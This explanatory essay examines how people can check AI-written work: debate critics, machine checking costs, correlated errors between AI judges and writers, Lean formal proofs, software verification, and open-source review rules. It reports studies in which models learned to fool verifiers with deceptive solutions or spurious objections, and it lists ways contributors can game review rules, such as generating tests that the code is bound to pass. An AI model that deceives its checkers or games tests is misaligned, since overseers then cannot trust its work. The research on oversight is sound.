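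An alternative is to reward the critic for the true verdict. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a fixed set of solutions and known answers. When the critic only had to classify each solution as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When it had to convince the judge of the true verdict, by defending right solutions and refuting wrong ones, it improved only slowly. The critic therefore had more difficulty persuading the judge than finding the truth. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or too inconsistent, for the critic to learn from.

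Attacking a flawed solution seems easier to learn, because the critic can point to one mistake or exploit a weakness in the judge. But the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. So even after confirming a flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem again, which removes much of the benefit of having the flaw pointed out.

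These problems all had answers that software could check. Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar study by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Even a well-trained critic can't point out the flaw in an obfuscated argument if it can't find it.

### Cheaper machine checks

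Machine checking is getting cheaper quickly. Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline slows to 4.7-fold a year once a performance level is two years old. It also varies with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year for two mathematics benchmarks.

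If the price of checking an article in *VEX-Bench* fell 13-fold, it would drop from about 18 cents to 1.4 cents. But if the price of writing one fell at the same rate, from 1.45 cents to 0.11 cents, checking would still cost about 12 times as much as writing. These estimates assume that performance stays constant. If better writers make subtler errors, the checker has to improve too, and the newest models have not had the largest price drops.

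Human review soon costs more than the machine checks. Suppose every 18-cent check raises one alarm, and a fact-checker who earns $40 an hour takes five minutes to judge it. Each alarm then costs $3.51 in total. If the price of machine checks falls 13-fold, the total is still $3.35. Cheaper checks save much more if developers use the extra computation to reduce false alarms, or if people accept the machine's results without reviewing them.

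Developers could also run cheaper checks repeatedly. If each check catches 70% of errors and the checks are independent, two catch 91% and three catch about 97%. But suppose that out of 100 errors, the checker always misses 20 and has an 87.5% chance of catching each of the other 80. One check still catches 70 on average, but two catch only about 79, and no number of checks can catch more than 80.

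### Errors that models have in common

A checker's blind spots do the most damage when the writer shares them, because the writer then tends to make the errors that the checker misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

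Suppose a checker answers each question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the writer's. If the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the writer got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the writer on 60% of that half, it misses 30% of the writer's errors. If its wrong answers were instead picked at random from three possible ones, it would miss about 17%.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong answers would mislead anyone, including people. This doesn't help an overseer, since a checker misled by the same answer still misses the error. But some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys, in which case accurate models would agree because they were right.

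Using a checker from another company seems to help only a little. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, when two models were both wrong, they were 2 to 7 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, after adjusting for accuracy and some other features. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

The overlap also distorts AI judges' scores. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, with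 known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores even after adjusting for accuracy.

Both studies tested models that are now old, but newer evidence also shows a large overlap in errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

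The vote among the 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 were wrong on the same question only 1.6% of the time. So in about 90% of the cases where the vote was wrong, at least one model had the right answer. Disagreement among the models could therefore flag most of the vote's errors. The share of false alarms would depend on how often the models also disagree when the majority is right, and a person would still have to work out which model to believe.

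When Codex writes code, OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs of a shared weakness by comparing how often authors changed their code after the reviewer's comments. They did so after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on those written by people. The researchers conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code.

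But this comparison mostly measures precision, because an error that Codex makes and then misses in review produces no comment and so doesn't affect either percentage. When the team reduced the reviewer's computation, its recall on known issues dropped faster for AI-written code than for human code. This could be because the reviewer shares blind spots with the model that wrote the code, or because errors in AI-written code are harder to spot.

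A checker that runs the code or looks up a reference depends less on what it and the model it checks both learned in training. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each AI judge against known answers, separately for each model it judges.

As an AI reviewer improves, people who check random samples of the work it has passed need more time to find each remaining error. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of those, about 0.2% of the outputs it passes are wrong. If each human check takes 30 minutes and catches 70% of errors, people would need roughly 350 hours to find one error the reviewer missed.

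## Requiring work to arrive in a form that is cheap to check

AI critics have to review work in whatever form they receive it, but an organisation can refuse work that is hard to check. The council, for instance, could require every reference in its drinking-water report to include a link and the exact sentence that supports the claim.

Requiring work to be easy to check moves effort to the producer, who prepares the work once so that each reader doesn't have to do the reconstruction that Ma describes. If the preparation takes *a* extra effort and saves *s* effort for each of the *k* people who check the work themselves, it reduces total effort when *ks* > *a*.

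Suppose adding the link and the sentence takes two minutes per reference, or four hours for all 120, and cuts the time to check a reference from three minutes to 30 seconds. A full check then takes one hour instead of six, so the preparation saves time overall even if only one person does a full check. If readers check just ten references each, each reader saves 25 minutes, and it takes ten readers to make up for the four hours. Readers who rely on a colleague's check save no time and don't count towards *k*.

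Producers do the work of making their output easy to check, but other people get the benefit, so producers will often skip it unless somebody requires it. An AI system could do this work for them, but a model that cites a nonexistent article can also fabricate a quotation from it. The requirement still helps, because a reader can spot a dead link in seconds.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics has the strictest version of this requirement. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked, usually by computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the most popular software for this among mathematicians, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every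 step follows.

Suppose a proof replaces −(*a* − *b*) with −*a* − *b*. A tired referee could miss the wrong sign on page 90, but Lean rejects the step because the two expressions are not equal. When *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, for example, the first is 1 and the second is −1. Brandolini's law depends on plausible errors being easy to make, and being plausible is not enough for a proof to pass Lean's check.

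The kernel itself can have bugs. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions one already found. Lean's creator points out in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel is small and that other programs can check exported proofs independently.

Authors can also leave gaps in a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the Lean keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof and lets Lean accept everything built on it. An author might instead add an unproved assumption as an axiom, or use a command that relies on a larger program than the kernel for part of the checking. Software can search the code for all of these, so checking for them is a bounded task.

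It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what the author intended. Xena's example is a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The attempt uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Lean accepts the statement, but it is false and can't be proved, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A formal statement can misstate the intended theorem and still be true. If a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean mistakenly required *n* to be both above 2 and below 2, no such *n* would exist, so the statement would be trivially true. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, but that proof would not establish Fermat's theorem.

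A Lean expert can usually check a statement easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. According to Xena, the file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. At half a minute per line, reading those lines would take about 47 hours, while reading all the imported code would take more than 2,000.

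As of November 2026, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a wrong definition could easily have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

A shared library reduces the work of checking definitions. Hales says Mathlib, Lean's main library, has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. Human experts check what goes into it, and later authors can use a definition without anyone checking it again, so *k* is very large.

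This also makes mistakes in a library serious. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome a large formalisation effort but warn that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage. For example, a wrong definition could enter a widely used library and spread to every theorem that relies on it.

### The falling price of formal proof

Until recently, writing a formal proof that a computer can check took too much work for most mathematicians to bother. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. If it saved a month for each person who wanted to verify the theorem, 240 people would have to use it before it saved as much time as it took.

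AI can now write long mathematical proofs in a form that software can check. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can formally verify their own papers.

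Long formal proofs still take some computing resources to check, though no person had to read the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof to check it. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at that proof, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

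On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said they would go in an online repository with rules for revising them. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The repository's introduction, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

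OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code.

This is weak evidence that formal checking works. The three manuscripts failed because of a single error, and since about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, an error in a random manuscript would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without code. The better reason to expect formal checking to help is that Lean would have rejected the faulty step if the formal proof had included it.

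Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. Partial code is still useful because a referee can concentrate on the rest of the paper, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main result.

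Many of the papers still needed some of the remaining checks in mid-November, though Xena gives no reason to expect failures. If an expert needed 20 minutes to compare each formal statement with its paper, 290 comparisons would take about 97 hours. Refereeing the same number of papers by hand, at a week each, would take more than five years. Formal proof can therefore save most of the human work, but people still have to do the remaining checks.

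### Proofs about software

A formal proof can also show that a program does what it should, as long as someone can state precisely what that is. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Such proofs used to take experts years.

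The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether any crashes it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that software converted existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. An input of that size has more than 500 million bits, so testing could never cover every possible input.

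*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that are too long for anyone to review by hand but that a proof checker called Rocq can check. The proof for a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions runs to about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. While working on the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a library for reading structured text, could make the library write past the end of its allotted memory.

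The proofs cover less than a phrase like "123 verified libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes three limits. The proofs apply only to 239 entry points, the places where the tests call into the libraries, and an application might call a library another way. They also assume that inputs are under 64 megabytes and that the computer behaves like the project's model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, which a real machine might not.

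The proofs are also limited to showing that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that converts dates could get every date wrong and still exit normally. Proving that a program gives the right output requires a specification of the right output. The project had one in at least one case, where Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard.

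These proofs are useful for security because memory errors are a common way for attackers to take over a program. They don't show whether the code does what a company's customers want, which is usually what a reviewer of AI-written code has to decide.

### Arguments recorded as graphs

Most reports and scientific papers cannot be formally proved, because their conclusions depend on evidence and judgement. For these, Ma proposes blueprints, which record an argument as a graph. The nodes are claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and the links show which ones support, expand or contradict others. The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to split a long theorem into small claims before formalising it, so that many people, including some who are not experts on the whole theorem, can work on separate parts.

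A blueprint accompanies the paper and doesn't replace it. A reader can check one link in the blueprint without reading the rest. Ma hopes this will also help AI checkers, since existing ones have low precision and recall on whole manuscripts, where the evidence for a claim may be many pages away.

A blueprint of the council's analysis of lead levels would have one node for the claim that new pipes cut those levels by 30% and another for the measured fall from 3.0 to 2.1. It should also have a node for the assumption that nothing else changed. A reader who saw that node might well ask about other districts. But an author who never noticed the assumption would leave it out, and the graph would still look complete.

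Splitting an argument into steps doesn't settle whether the whole argument is sound. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps and a reader is 99% sure of each, the reader can be only about 37% sure that all of them hold, assuming independent errors. A language model can also generate a tidy graph of claims and evidence as easily as tidy prose. Links to data the reader can open, or to code the reader can run, are harder to fake than a node labelled "evidence".

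Ma presents the saving as the design's purpose and offers a working prototype as a proof of concept. Building a good blueprint takes expert judgement, and what counts as good varies between fields. Whether the design saves more work than it adds also depends on *k*. Many papers have few readers who would check them closely, and for those papers *a* would have to be small.

The closest measurement comes from software. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a file in which an open-source project lists its risk categories and the evidence it expects for each. A contributor's AI agent uses the file to prepare an evidence package, which the contributor confirms before a maintainer looks at the change.

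Fifteen people then reviewed contributions with and without this material. They identified the exact risk category in 37 of 38 cases with it and in 15 of 37 without it. They also rated the support for their review at 6.14 on a seven-point scale with the material, compared with 3.27 without it. In a separate test, 15 other people prepared 45 packages. All 45 represented the essential information correctly, and 41 passed a strict format check.

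These results show, unsurprisingly, that reviewers can recover information more easily when somebody has prepared it in a standard form. Recovering a risk category is different from finding a bug, so the experiment doesn't establish how many errors such packages would help reviewers catch.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model so that its ordinary output is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They trained a larger model to write both correct solutions that the verifier would accept and incorrect solutions that would fool it.

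As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions written in the honest role and worse at judging those written in the deceptive one. The method therefore made honest work easier to check but offered no protection from a model that was trying to mislead. The model also solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax.

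A more legible but less accurate model reduces undetected errors only if people check enough of its work. Suppose an ordinary model gets 150 of 1,000 answers wrong and people catch 60% of the errors they look at, while a more legible model gets 200 wrong and people catch 90%. If people check every answer, 60 of the ordinary model's errors go undetected, compared with 20 of the legible model's. If they check only a fifth of the answers, 132 of the ordinary model's errors go undetected, compared with 164 of the legible model's.

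Kenton and colleagues more recently trained a model with a critic, and it was also somewhat less accurate than one rewarded directly for right answers. But their experiment used an AI judge, so it doesn't show whether people would find the solutions easier to check.

### Rules for contributors

Open-source projects already make contributors do some of the checking. They have little choice, since anyone can submit code. DataFusion's growing backlog shows what can happen when submissions take almost no effort.

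Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries with experience of code review. The survey was about reviewability, meaning whether a change comes with enough context and evidence for a reviewer to use their time well, whereas most discussion of AI-written code is about whether it is correct. An unfinished change whose author says what is missing can be easier to review than a correct change whose purpose nobody explains.

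Respondents were willing to review an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and evidence of testing beyond the project's automatic checks. They also wanted the contributor to answer questions and someone to maintain the code once it was in use. Rahman, Alam and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when these things are missing.

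Survey respondents said what they would do in hypothetical situations. Their answers are better evidence of what reviewers want than of what reviewers do, or of whether meeting reviewers' conditions saves time.

Many projects have turned such conditions into rules. A study cited by Rahman, Alam and colleagues found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

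Other rules restrict what reaches a reviewer. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) describes how Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, requires contributors to get approval for significant changes before submitting them. Maintainers can then turn down an unwanted feature after reading a paragraph instead of a thousand lines of code. The maintainers of the drawing tool tldraw went further and temporarily closed the project to outside pull requests.

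Contributors can satisfy many of these rules with more generated text. Maintainers of typescript-eslint, a tool that checks code for problems, complain that AI-written descriptions of pull requests are often "nearly-verbatim descriptions of the code diff", the list of changed lines. A reviewer then has more to read and learns nothing new. The table shows how someone could comply with each rule without doing the work it is meant to require.

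| Rule | Work it should save the reviewer | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | Understanding a large change all at once | Splitting the change into many small ones |
| Stated reasons | Working out what the change is for | Having an AI model write a plausible reason |
| Evidence of testing | Designing and running tests | Generating tests that the code is bound to pass |
| Named owner | Finding someone to answer questions and fix later faults | Pasting in an AI model's answers |
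| Limit on open submissions | Sorting through a flood of changes | Opening more accounts |

Some rules work better together. A contributor who splits a large change into twenty parts soon reaches DataFusion's limit of three open pull requests. Evidence of testing is more useful if the project requires a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, because software can confirm both results. This check takes a bounded amount of work, and a written description alone can't satisfy it, but passing shows only that the change does what the test measures.

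Stated reasons are the easiest requirement to fake, but they may still be worth having because a reviewer can ask about them, and a contributor who doesn't understand the change will often struggle to answer. But the exchange takes the reviewer's time, and typescript-eslint's maintainers don't want to end up "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance".

The other main objection is that rules deter newcomers. Suppose a project receives 100 submissions a month, of which 20 are good, and each takes an hour to review. Suppose new rules deter 60% of the poor submissions and 25% of the good ones, and cut the review time to 40 minutes each. The project then reviews 47 submissions in about 31 hours. It saves about 69 hours a month and loses five good contributions, or one for about every 14 hours saved.

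Whether that is a good trade depends on what the lost contributors would have done later. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite research which found that casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular projects but made less than 2% of the changes, so a project that lost some of them would get only slightly less code in the short run. But *You can contribute if you* (2026), a framework for AI contribution policies, stresses that projects need future maintainers, who learn and earn trust by contributing. It also argues that policies must not exclude people who can take part only with the help of AI.

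Newcomers already seem to be finding it harder to get their contributions accepted. In a study of 294 repositories, also cited in the survey paper, the merge rate for one-time contributors' submissions was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. This could reflect stricter treatment of newcomers, worse submissions, or both. In older research, about 30% of people whose contributions had failed said the experience put them off contributing.

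Projects could reduce this harm by judging newcomers on how they take part in the current review, which the survey's respondents emphasised over reputation alone. Someone with no track record can still explain a change, respond to criticism and fix a failing test. A rule favouring people with many accepted contributions would be quicker to apply, but newcomers could not meet it.
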